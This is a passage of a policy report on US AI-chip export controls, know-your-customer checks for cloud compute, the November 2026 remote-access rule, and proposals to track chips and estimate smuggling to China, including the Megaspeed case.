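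2,496 ÷ 5.92 ≈ 422 square millimetres

Nvidia could make the chip larger without making it faster, but the chip would then cost more to produce for the same performance. Even the larger chip would fall into a middle category, in which the exporter had to notify BIS and wait 25 days for an answer.

| Type of chip | Processing score | Density | Requirement for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre | 4,800 or more | Any | Full licence, usually refused |
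| Data centre | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Full licence, usually refused |
| Data centre | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | Notification |
| Data centre | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 | Notification |
| Other, such as gaming | 4,800 or more | Any | Notification |
| Other, such as gaming | Below 4,800 | Any | None under this rule |

CSET noted in its explainer on the revision that a processing threshold of 1,600 alone would have covered consumer gaming chips and discontinued data-centre chips that the government did not want to restrict. The separate treatment of gaming chips avoided this side effect, though Nvidia's fastest gaming card, the RTX 4090, still fell into the notification category.

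Nvidia (2023) told investors on the day of the announcement that the new requirement covered the A100, A800, H100, H800 and several other products. It expected no meaningful near-term effect on its results because demand elsewhere was so strong. The revision was due to take effect on 17 November, but Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023) reports that the government told Nvidia on 23 October that the limits already applied to its data-centre chips scoring 4,800 or more. Nvidia had been able to sell the A800 in China for about a year.

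BIS also extended the chip restrictions, which in 2022 had applied to China and Macau, to 43 more countries by CSET's count, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. BIS would normally approve licences for most buyers in the added countries but refuse them for Chinese companies' subsidiaries there. Chinese subsidiaries anywhere else in the world now needed a licence too. In CSET's examples, the French cloud company OVHcloud would probably get permission to import H100s into Saudi Arabia, but Alibaba would not. BIS would consider an application from Tencent's German subsidiary on its merits. Chinese companies could still rent the same chips from foreign cloud providers, and BIS asked for comments on whether to make providers identify their customers.

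### From possible tools to gaps in a rule

Before October 2022, compute governance researchers had mostly asked what governments might do, as in GovAI's ideas list and Heim's essays of 2021. Once the controls existed, they could look for mistakes in them. Allen's first paper on the rule listed six problems. Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries could buy more chips than they needed and smuggle the excess into China. The US government had been slow to blacklist Chinese chip designers. China could concentrate on older chips, some federal research funding might be helping it, and US allies had not joined the controls. He thought the most important problem might be that BIS had too little money and staff for its much harder job.

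Other analysts took up parts of this list. The CSIS paper on strategy and budgets compared the policy's ambitions with the means of enforcing them, while CSIS's *Seismic Shift* built on Allen's analysis to discuss the implications for American companies and allies. CNAS's *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (2022), published in December, considered whether the government should have spent more time persuading allies first, and whether it had squandered leverage it would need later. In *China's Pursuit of Defense Technologies*, Allen (2023) gave evidence on export controls in April to a commission that advises Congress on China. The Wire China later described him as one of the most influential analysts in Washington on the subject.

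Researchers closer to AI safety also took up the chip controls. In June 2023, Heim, Tim Fist of CNAS and the writer Jordan Schneider published an article in *Foreign Policy* about how Chinese firms were evading them. In October, Fist and Erich Grunewald, who had made the headcount for 80,000 Hours, published a CNAS report on chip smuggling. The work also became more detailed. For its explainer on the 2023 revision, CSET checked more than 100 chips against the new thresholds. The published rule left out some of the details CSET needed, so to calculate performance density it relied on a Commerce Department official's statement at a briefing that the area included a chip's built-in cache but not separate stacks of memory.

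Research topics clearly changed after the rule, but the rule was not the only reason the field grew. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks later, which drew much more public attention to AI than the rule did. Studies of smuggling and chip thresholds would hardly have existed in that form without the rule. The wider growth in people and projects in 2023 could have happened anyway, and nobody seems to have counted compute governance researchers before the rule.

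The evidence that the rule brought in new funding is weaker still. Open Philanthropy made its largest commitments to CSET before the rule, in 2019 (the founding grant) and 2021 (about $39 million). Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic organization of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, paid for Allen's October 2022 paper. Eric Schmidt had also founded the organization that hosted Sullivan's speech. These grants show only that analysts of export controls had wealthy supporters.

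### How much the think tanks influenced the rule

The clearest connection between the earlier research and the rule is the people who moved into government. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, went to the White House in 2021. Tarun Chhabra, also a senior CSET staff member, ran the technology directorate of the National Security Council, which Sullivan led. Ben Buchanan also joined the administration, and Khan later worked on chip policy at both the council and the Commerce Department. People who had studied the chip supply chain at CSET could therefore have drawn on that knowledge in government, but the public record does not show who chose the figures 600 and 4,800.

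The rule's controls on chipmaking equipment resemble what CSET had proposed, but its controls on chips went further. Khan and Flynn had wanted to deny chips to particular users, and the government denied them to nearly everyone in China. BIS may have chosen the broader controls simply because it saw how the earlier restrictions on military users had failed. In the rule, it cited US intelligence assessments and previous decisions to blacklist Chinese organizations.

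Industry had a recognized role in the technical details of the controls, but commenters complained that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had not consulted them enough. BIS replied in 2023 that it had consulted its technical advisory committees, which bring in experts from companies, before the October 2022 rule, and had worked extensively with them afterwards on the revised chip test. It added that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stock up on chipmaking equipment and supercomputer parts.

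Allen's paper explained the 2022 rule after it was issued, so it cannot have shaped the rule. He is more likely to have influenced the revision, since his first complaint was about foreign subsidiaries and BIS began to restrict them a year later. But BIS attributed its changes to public reporting, comments and intelligence, and news reports had described Chinese companies buying chips through subsidiaries, so several people could have noticed the same gap. Before October 2022, the think tanks' main contribution was probably to provide an understanding of which parts of the supply chain the United States could control, and some of the officials who knew how to use it. Most of their work on the chip rules came later, in response to decisions the government had already made.

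### National security and AI safety

The 2022 rule is entirely a national security measure. BIS described what China's government might do with AI and did not discuss accidents or systems that their developers could not control. In the 2023 text, BIS used the terms "frontier AI models" and "dual-use AI foundation models", which were also common in AI safety research by then, but the danger it described was still that China would use the models for weapons, cyberattacks and military planning.

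Someone worried mainly about AI safety would look at the same chips differently, because a careless American company could be as dangerous as a careless Chinese one, and a careful laboratory in Beijing might be no great concern. *The US expands restrictions on AI exports to China*, a quickly written forum post, summarized the new policy for people interested in global catastrophic risks and listed open questions about how it would affect those risks.

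Some of the leading researchers were concerned about both national security and the risks of advanced AI. Matheny published an article on reducing the risk of human extinction in 2007, long before he ran CSET and worked on technology and national security in the White House. Flynn worked on AI governance at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute before he wrote about export controls. Heim began studying chips because of his interest in the risks of advanced AI, and by 2023 he was analysing gaps in the export controls. For someone with both concerns, a larger American lead in AI could be useful because it would give American developers time to slow down and test their models without being overtaken.

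That argument depends on the developers using the lead for caution, which the chip rules did not require. The two aims can also conflict. A government trying to win a technological race has reason to hurry its own companies, while one worried about the technology itself may want everyone to slow down. Such a government may also need China's cooperation to check that no one is secretly training dangerous models, and China is less likely to cooperate with a government that is trying to shut down its chip industry.

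## Identity checks on cloud customers

The 2022 rule covered chips a company shipped but not chips it rented out, so a Chinese developer could train a model on a foreign cloud company's A100s and download the result. The *Financial Times* reported in March 2023 that iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition company on the US blacklist since 2019, was renting access to A100s.

This was legal because providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to export rules. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS reached this conclusion in January 2009. BIS reaffirmed it in 2014, years before anyone had trained a large language model.

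American cloud companies were not required to check who their customers were before renting them AI chips. In the first half of 2023, Fist, Heim and Schneider described this gap in a *Foreign Policy* article, and CSET's "Controlling Access to Compute via the Cloud" discussed how the government might close it.

Microsoft, one of the largest cloud providers, proposed that providers be required to check their customers' identities. Its "Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future", published in May 2023, borrowed the idea of know-your-customer (KYC) checks from banking. The proposal would have put work on Microsoft's own cloud business, though a company of its size could handle that work more easily than a small competitor. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) set out the most detailed version in October. Janet Egan was then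 at the Harvard Kennedy School. The scheme was meant to serve two of the camps in compute governance, by closing the gap in the export controls and by letting the government know who was training frontier models.

### How the scheme would work

The checks would apply only to customers above a compute threshold. Egan and Heim suggested initially setting it at about the amount of compute used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, Anthropic's best model at the time. Only a handful of models had reached that level. Training GPT-4 cost about $50 million on the estimate they used, so any customer affected could afford the administrative costs. The government would regularly review the threshold with industry, and might lower it as algorithms became more efficient or raise it if society became better at coping with powerful models.

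Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour and know which chips they are renting out, so they can estimate a customer's total FLOP without looking at the customer's data or code. But they cannot know the total in advance, because it grows as the customer works. Egan and Heim thought this would rarely matter. A customer who wants thousands of chips usually has to negotiate with a sales team, and the company already checks that such a customer can pay. For customers whose usage grows gradually, the company would set warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold. Anyone who reached the threshold without completing the identity checks would lose access.

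A customer would provide its company name, proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number and a list of its directors and senior managers. It would also identify its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately control a company or own at least 25 per cent of it. For each owner, the provider would record any aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and identity document number. The provider would compare all this with government registries. Most companies have already given their banks the same information, so Egan and Heim expected little difficulty collecting it.

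The customer would also say in general terms what it would use the chips for and whether it planned to sublet them. The provider would watch for signs that the statement was wrong, such as a usage pattern typical of training from a customer that had described a chatbot service.

Providers would keep records on all these customers but report only those that matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government. Most of the suggested warning signs concern foreign adversaries. They include being on a US sanctions list or the Entity List (the Commerce Department's export blacklist), owners or board members with strong ties to a country of concern, large data flows to such a country, and unclear sources of funding. Another sign is a request for much more compute than developers typically use for the most advanced models, which could also apply to OpenAI or Google preparing their next model. Reports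 of such requests would give the government early notice of a jump in capabilities, whoever was responsible.

A new unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme. It could order a provider to suspend a customer. It could also fine providers that deliberately broke the rules, and perhaps pay employees who reported violations. Egan and Heim worried that the cloud companies would know far more than the officials supervising them, so they wanted the unit to bring in outside researchers and learn from governments with more experience of regulating AI.

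Egan and Heim also wanted other countries to adopt similar checks, because customers who valued privacy might otherwise move to less regulated providers. They cited an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide were large enough for a big training run. American companies owned most of these data centres, but only a minority of the centres held AI chips, and nobody knew how many. Egan and Heim's model was the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries set up in 1989 to agree on standards against money laundering. It publishes a list of countries with weak safeguards, and banks elsewhere treat customers from those countries with extra suspicion. The United States could threaten to withhold chips from countries that refused to join a similar body for compute, but Egan and Heim preferred to begin with diplomacy.

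### Renting as an alternative to a ban

A bill introduced in Congress in July 2023 would have prohibited support for the "remote use or cloud use" of restricted chips by anyone in China or Macau. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban, arguing that American cloud companies and chip designers would lose part of their market, and that China would put all its effort into its own chips or find access elsewhere.

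Egan and Heim also thought that renting out chips gave the United States more control than selling them, because a cloud company can see how much compute a customer is using and can cut the customer off. They therefore proposed refusing above-threshold compute only to organizations on the Entity List without a licence. The government could use the KYC records to learn how other Chinese customers were using American chips, and add restrictions if it found a reason to. But this control ends once a customer has downloaded a finished model's weights, so the provider has to become suspicious before then.

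A deeper disagreement is over whether anyone can sort Chinese customers into safe and dangerous ones. Allen reads the 2022 rule as a sign that the Biden administration had given up trying. Checks on cloud customers depend on the same kind of sorting but are more likely to work, because a cloud provider has a continuing relationship with the customer, whereas a chip exporter may never hear from the buyer again. But even a perfect identity check at the time of rental would not reveal that a civilian company in China will later pass its finished model to the army.

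### What happened with banks

American banks have had to report large cash transactions since the early 1970s, under the Bank Secrecy Act. They now also identify customers and beneficial owners, examine riskier customers more closely and report suspicious activity to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. Egan and Heim relied mainly on this history, much of it discouraging, for evidence of how know-your-customer (KYC) requirements work in practice.

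From 1972 to 1985, regulators did not enforce the reporting duty, and many banks ignored it. In 1985 the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000, and reports from banks rose sharply. Egan and Heim concluded that a regulator of cloud companies should be willing to impose substantial fines from the start.

Banks had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so people who wanted to avoid attention divided their money among several accounts or days, a practice called structuring. Congress made structuring a crime in 1986, although Egan and Heim attribute the ban to the PATRIOT Act of 2001. A published compute threshold would encourage cloud customers to divide their computing in the same way.

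The costs are also high. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on compliance with financial crime rules in the United States in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide. The estimate comes from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance products and so has an interest in the problem looking large. It also covers a huge number of institutions and customers, so a scheme that applied to a few dozen customers of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and similar companies would cost far less. Costs would rise if the government lowered the threshold or extended the checks to ordinary cloud accounts.

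None of these figures measures how much crime the checks prevent. For a cloud scheme, it matters more whether a determined state could get past them, and shell companies have been a persistent problem for FinCEN. Egan and Heim had some hope for a new requirement, due to begin in January 2024, that companies registered in the United States tell FinCEN who owned them. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted American companies from it, so the questions cloud providers ask their customers matter more than Egan and Heim expected. In November 2026 FinCEN proposed three changes to the rules on the information that banks collect about the owners of business accounts, including how often they must collect it, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026).

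### One training run and four providers

Suppose that the threshold is 10^26 FLOP, the figure in the October 2023 executive order, and that a developer wants to do a training run of exactly that size in 90 days. It uses H100s at 40 per cent of their nominal speed:

10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 7.78×10^6 seconds ≈ 3.1×10^21 FLOP per chip

10^26 FLOP ÷ 3.1×10^21 FLOP per chip ≈ 32,000 chips

A single provider that received an order for 32,000 chips would start the checks. If the developer instead rents 8,000 chips from each of four providers, each provides 2.5×10^25 FLOP, a quarter of the threshold and too little to trigger even the 50 per cent warning. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, each contract would still be worth about $35 million, so all four sales teams would know the customer, but not how much compute it was renting in total.

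The result depends on how providers convert chip-hours into FLOP. They know how long a customer had the chips but not how efficiently it used them. If the regulator told them to assume that the chips ran at full nominal speed, each of the four providers would record 6.2×10^25 FLOP, which would trigger the first warning. Developers also use compute on trial runs and corrections. Egan and Heim note that the whole process may take two to four times as much compute as the final training run, so a developer who rented everything from the same four providers would use between half and all of the threshold at each.

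Egan and Heim relied partly on the slower connections between data centres to discourage customers from splitting training across them. Better methods of training across several sites would weaken that protection.

Providers could detect a training run split among them by comparing their customers, but US antitrust law limits what competitors may tell one another. A shared list of the largest AI customers and their orders would also be commercially valuable. Egan and Heim wanted the antitrust authorities to publish guidance on what was allowed, and thought that Congress might have to pass a law protecting the exchange. They cited a precedent in cybersecurity, where the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had said that properly designed sharing of threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

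Providers can also use private set intersection to compare customer lists without showing them to each other. In one version, each company scrambles its customers' identity numbers with its own secret key. The companies then exchange the scrambled lists, and each applies its key to the other's list. A customer on both lists now has the same code on each, while the other entries reveal nothing useful. But if a developer has used four shell companies, their tax numbers will not match. The providers would have to compare beneficial owners instead, which works only if the customers reported them truthfully. After finding a match, someone would still have to add up the customer's compute across providers.

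Customer privacy makes it harder to check what the chips are doing. Cloud companies promise not to look at their customers' work, and some sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to look. Training a model and serving it to millions of users (inference) can both require thousands of chips, so the size of an order may not show which one the customer is doing. Egan and Heim suggested looking at how the customer wants the chips connected, which the provider knows from the order, and they planned to study whether network traffic patterns could distinguish training from inference. They expected industry to strongly oppose anything more intrusive. Even this limited scheme would give the state new information about private computing, and some critics feared that it would lead to wider surveillance.

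The scheme was also of little use where a developer owned its data centres. Google, for example, does not rent computing power to train its models, so it would be checking itself. Egan and Heim thought that such companies should perhaps monitor their own use and keep records, but left the details to further research.

### Executive orders and an unfinished rule

The US government already had a plan to identify cloud customers, aimed at hackers who rented American servers to attack American targets. On 19 January 2021, the day before he left office, President Trump signed an order requiring the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers. The department had still not done so when Egan and Heim wrote, though the Biden administration had promised to in its 2023 cybersecurity strategy. Egan and Heim suggested building on the order, with a light check for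 every account and a thorough one above the compute threshold.

Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required the Commerce Department to propose rules under which American cloud companies would report any foreign customer training a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Until the department wrote its own definition, such a model was one trained with more than 10^26 operations on a very large cluster. Foreign companies that resold American cloud services would have to verify their customers' identities and pass on the same reports.

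The Commerce Department published its proposal on 29 January 2024. Cloud companies would have had to keep a written programme for identifying foreign customers and their beneficial owners, and the department could have restricted particular customers or whole countries. The identity checks had no compute threshold, so they would have applied to a foreigner renting one small web server. In this they were closer to the 2021 order on hackers than to Egan and Heim's scheme, and they would have cost much more than that scheme per dangerous customer found. The duty to report AI training was narrower. It covered only foreigners, because American developers were to report their own large training runs under another part of the executive order.

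The comment period ended in April 2024, and the department had not issued a final rule when Biden left office. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, which removed the basis for the AI reports. His own 2021 order, which the proposed rule was meant to carry out, remained in force.

California came closest to requiring checks on American customers. Its legislature passed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, in August 2024. The bill would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer renting enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, ask whether the customer intended to train one, and be able to shut the work down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

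Congress concentrated on China. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, sponsored the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the government control remote access to restricted technology as it controls exports. The House passed a first version in September 2024, but the Senate did not act on it. Lawler reintroduced the bill in 2025, telling Congress that the cloud gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the export restrictions, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). By November 2026 the House had passed this version too, but it was not yet law.

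Meanwhile, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was making customer checks a condition for getting chips. In October 2024, its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* created a way for trusted overseas data centres to get approval in advance. In January 2026, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, BIS began to review exports to China of Nvidia's H200, a successor to the H100, case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them. A licence requires "rigorous" know-your-customer (KYC) procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access. KYC had been proposed in 2023 as an alternative to selling chips to China.

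### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule on remote access itself on 16 November 2026. The rule came days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned amid scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the scandal. The Treasury and the National Security Council had written the text, according to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen that happen with a BIS rule.

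The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts chips according to how a data centre will use them, without treating the rental of a chip as an export. A company needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre if it knows that the centre will provide a "significant volume" of compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. If a data centre starts serving such customers after it has received the chips, its owner or operator needs a licence. BIS will decide on applications case by case, rather than impose the blanket ban that Egan and Heim opposed.

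Exporters and data centres must investigate their customers, including whether anyone in the listed countries indirectly owns them. This requirement most resembles know-your-customer (KYC) checks for cloud customers. The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sees a high risk of diversion. American companies' data centres in those five countries are exempt from the licence requirement if certain reports are made to the government.

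A volume of compute is significant if it exceeds 12 million points of total processing performance, the score that BIS uses for single chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H100 scores about 16,000:

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 per H100 ≈ 750 H100s

This is a limit on computing speed, whereas Egan and Heim proposed one on total FLOP. At 40 per cent of nominal speed, 750 H100s would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP. The lower limit makes it much harder to avoid the rule by splitting a rental between data centres. A Chinese developer that wanted 32,000 H100s without any provider needing a licence would have to rent from about 43 separate data centres. The rule also adds together "linked" data centres that share work over a network, but it is not obvious how one operator would learn that its customer was also renting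 from 42 others. The law firm Morrison Foerster regards the threshold and the method of adding data centres together as key issues for industry to comment on.

Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products or videos for users, are exempt. A Chinese social media company can therefore rent a large cluster to run its recommendations, and the same chips could train a language model. To rely on the exemption, a data centre operator needs to know what its customer is doing, but cloud companies have promised not to look at that information.

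The rule took effect on the day it was published in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, which Morrison Foerster confirms was 19 November. Press reports differed on the date, and the Associated Press wrote on 16 November that the rule had taken effect immediately. Under the rule, data centres that were already providing significant compute to the listed companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue, or they face possible export restrictions. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) instead described a 90-day period for companies with pending or ongoing chip sales. In May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) had issued guidance that legitimate data centre operators did not have to halt their existing activities.

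BIS issued the measure as an "interim final rule", which took effect before the public could comment. Comments are due by 19 January 2027. The 2024 proposal went through the slower procedure and never became law. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the new rule for closing loopholes that China had been "exploiting for years", according to the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

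The rule appears to leave a loophole for Chinese companies that rent chips inside the United States. It applies to exports and transfers abroad, and BIS describes its target as American technology in foreign data centres. Under the 2009 opinion, a Chinese company that rents H100s in Virginia receives no export. The 2024 proposal would have made the cloud company identify that customer, and Lawler's bill would let the government require a licence. The new rule also omits the part of Egan and Heim's scheme unrelated to China, an early warning to the government when any customer orders far more compute than developers have used before.

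## Tracking chips after they are sold

An export licence names a buyer and a destination, but the buyer can resell the chips once they arrive. Unless someone reports the sale, the government will still believe the chips are at the licensed destination. Schemes for inspecting AI training have the same weakness. Inspectors can visit every data centre a developer has declared and still miss chips it bought second-hand and installed elsewhere. By 2023 several researchers had concluded that governments needed to know where AI chips were before most other rules about them could work.

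BIS, the American export-control agency, had few means of tracking chips after they were sold. According to CSIS, it had fewer than 600 employees to police exports of all sensitive technology. In 2021 it made about 1,000 checks on buyers worldwide, for all goods.

### A registry and random spot checks

In CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald proposed that BIS keep a registry of exported AI chips. Exporters would supply the data as a condition of their licence, which BIS would normally grant, and owners would report any chip they resold, lost or destroyed. Every two weeks BIS would pick chips at random and tell their owners to present them for inspection.

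Visiting the data centre is the most reliable way to check a chip, but chips are small enough that the owner could instead post one to any of 30 US trade offices around the world. The deadline would be too short for the owner to retrieve the chip from China or Russia. Staff would compare the chip's identity number with the registry, look for tampering, check the parcel's receipts for where it was sent from, and return the chip within a day or two. If no chip arrived, BIS could investigate the owner and any previous owners, or temporarily bar the owner from buying more.

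Fist and Grunewald estimated that companies had exported about a million controlled chips by 2023. If smugglers had taken 10,000 of them, 229 random checks would have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one smuggled chip, so about 460 checks a year would give that chance every six months. They put the cost at about $11 million a year, or 5 per cent of the BIS budget, nearly all of it for the salaries of 33 people. Ten times as many checks would raise the cost by less than a tenth. The checks would barely disrupt data centres, which would have to pull out one chip in 2,000 each year for inspection, while perhaps one in 20 breaks down and needs replacing anyway.

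The weak point is enforcement after a check finds a chip missing. If 10,000 chips out of a million were missing, those 229 checks would reveal two or three missing chips on average. Honest owners also lose and scrap hardware, so a missing chip would justify an investigation but wouldn't prove smuggling. By then the other missing chips may have been in China for months. BIS could stop the buyer from getting more, unless the buyer was a shell company that had already closed.

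*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) starts earlier, at the factory. It describes a system for checking whether companies and countries obey rules on AI training. To establish which chips to check, an international group of governments would count AI chips as they came off the production line, perhaps with cameras on the most important machines. Fewer than two dozen factories could make suitable chips in 2023, and the group could spot a new one by watching sales of the machines that print circuits. Each firm that cut, packaged or shipped the chips would be responsible for any that disappeared while it held them. A directory would list each chip's permanent identity number and final owner.

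Counting chips at the factory shows whether any are missing from the directory. The CNAS registry could not detect missing chips, since it relied on exporters' reports and left out chips that stayed in the United States. But BIS could have set up that registry alone, while Shavit's directory needs the cooperation of every country with an advanced chip factory, including China. The directory would also lack many existing chips at the start. Shavit noted that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features, and that governments might be unable to find them.

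### Chips that report on themselves

Spot checks require staff, and the number of chips was growing much faster than BIS's staff. Two papers published in January 2024, after research in 2023, considered using on-chip mechanisms for part of this work. These are security features in a chip's hardware or firmware (its built-in control software) that report on or limit how the chip is used.

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, called export controls "lackluster as a stand-alone solution". Controls have to be broad to work, but broad controls reduce American companies' sales and encourage foreign customers to find suppliers outside the United States. If a chip could enforce conditions itself, the government could allow more sales. Many chips already have some of the features needed for this. They run only firmware that the manufacturer has signed,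 and they hold a secret key that can be used to prove their identity.

The other paper, "Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms", is by Gabriel Kulp, Lennart Heim and colleagues at RAND. One of its two designs, which Sastry and colleagues also discussed, lets a chip communicate quickly only with a fixed group of other chips. The other, offline licensing, stops a chip after a certain amount of work until its owner loads a new code signed by the manufacturer or a regulator. A smuggled chip would eventually run out of codes and stop working, so nobody would have to find it. The regulator would still need a reliable record of rightful owners, because otherwise it would keep sending codes to the smuggler's front company.

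Aarne and colleagues expected on-chip mechanisms to take between 18 months and four years to develop, and the new chips to take about another four years to become common enough to matter. The owner also has physical access to the chip and unlimited time to attack it. Shavit accepted that a capable owner can defeat a chip's protections, but argued that most physical attacks leave damage that an inspector would see. On-chip mechanisms would then reduce the need for inspections without replacing them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) still described protection against attackers with a state's resources and the privacy of the chip's owner as open problems.

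### Working out location from signal delay

Satellite navigation is a poor way to locate a chip because the signals are weak inside buildings and an owner can fake them. Researchers instead proposed measuring how long the chip takes to respond to a message.

A server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back, and the server records the time for the round trip. The number is new each time, so nobody can prepare the answer in advance. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometres a second, and the message has to go both ways. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, its greatest possible distance is:

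300,000 km/s × 0.010 s ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so this chip cannot be there or on the Chinese mainland. The chip is probably well under 1,500 kilometres from Singapore, because light moves about a third more slowly in glass fibre and cables do not run straight. An owner can delay the chip's answer but cannot make it travel faster than light, so a chip can appear farther away than it is but never closer.

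A slow response proves very little about where a chip is. A response time of 40 milliseconds shows only that the chip is within 6,000 kilometres of the server. That range includes Beijing, but the chip might also be in Malaysia on a congested network. The method therefore needs trusted servers fairly close to the data centres. Even that may not be enough near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from China, and each millisecond of response time, including the time the chip takes to produce its signature, adds 150 kilometres to the possible distance.

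The test locates the secret key, so it locates the chip only if nobody has copied the key out of it. It also cannot show who is using the chip, so H100s in Malaysia would pass even if a Chinese company were renting them. Some legitimate data centres keep their machines off the internet for security, so a regulator cannot treat a missing response as proof of wrongdoing and would have to send an inspector. The method works within these limits, and engineers have built prototypes on H100s.

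### How many chips were smuggled

There was little evidence in 2023 that controlled chips were reaching China. There were reports of small underground markets in Shenzhen, and a video on Chinese social media appeared to show someone with four H100s. Fist and Grunewald guessed that hundreds of controlled chips, or possibly a few thousand, would reach China that year.

Fist and Grunewald were more worried about what an organized smuggling effort could achieve. They built on a longer study, *AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, 2023), estimated the chance of success on each possible route and ran simulations. They found that such an effort could probably obtain thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year, though the simulations gave anything from hundreds to hundreds of thousands under different plausible assumptions. The top of that range was about 4 per cent of the AI chips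 they expected the world to produce in 2025. Many of the inputs were personal judgements, and they asked readers to take the results mainly as a sign that large-scale smuggling was plausible.

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (CNAS, June 2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. It cited China's long history of smuggling American technology, strong demand for chips better than those sold legally, and press reports of particular deals. The Information, a technology news site, had found at least eight smuggling networks. The median is 14 times the number of chips that the proposed spot checks were meant to detect. The range is so wide because BIS never set up the registry, so nobody has a proper count.

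Criminal cases give a firmer minimum, if the charges hold up. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with illegally moving $2.5 billion worth of servers and AI technology to China, according to an NBC report relayed by the Russian state news agency Sputnik (2026). At $40,000 a chip, the price Fist and Grunewald used in 2023, that sum would buy about 60,000 chips. The real number is probably lower, since newer chips cost more and servers contain other expensive parts, but even 6,000 chips would exceed their guess for all of 2023.

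Some larger figures measure something else. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* cites an estimate that more than a million downgraded Nvidia chips reached China through grey markets. Nvidia sold many such chips legally, including the A800, so it is hard to tell how many of the million were contraband. CSIS also reports an allegation that Huawei used front companies to get more than two million chips from TSMC. Those would be Huawei's own chips, made to order, so tracking Nvidia's products would not have detected them.

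### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International, the Singapore company behind the Nvidia scandal, rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. Greenwood and Cameron's *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* traces the case to 2024, when US officials noticed suspicious activity. Singapore opened its own investigation in February 2025, over possible false declarations connected with server purchases. In May, US investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records, and in June Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. US officials later inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, and the Justice Department took charge of a criminal investigation.

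The Associated Press reported that Singapore's government said servers declared as going to Malaysia might have continued to another destination, and that Malaysia also began to look into re-exports. On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six affiliates on its export blacklist (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed*). The suspicions remain unproven.

This resembles the situation Fist and Grunewald had in mind, in which a large buyer in a third country takes delivery of chips and officials cannot tell where they go next. A working location check might have shown within minutes whether the servers were still in Malaysia. But lack of information was only part of the problem. More than two years after officials first noticed something suspicious, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict exports to Megaspeed. President Trump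 suggested that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. Better tracking would not have changed that reasoning, though it would have made the delay harder to defend.

### The Chip Security Act and the charge of back doors

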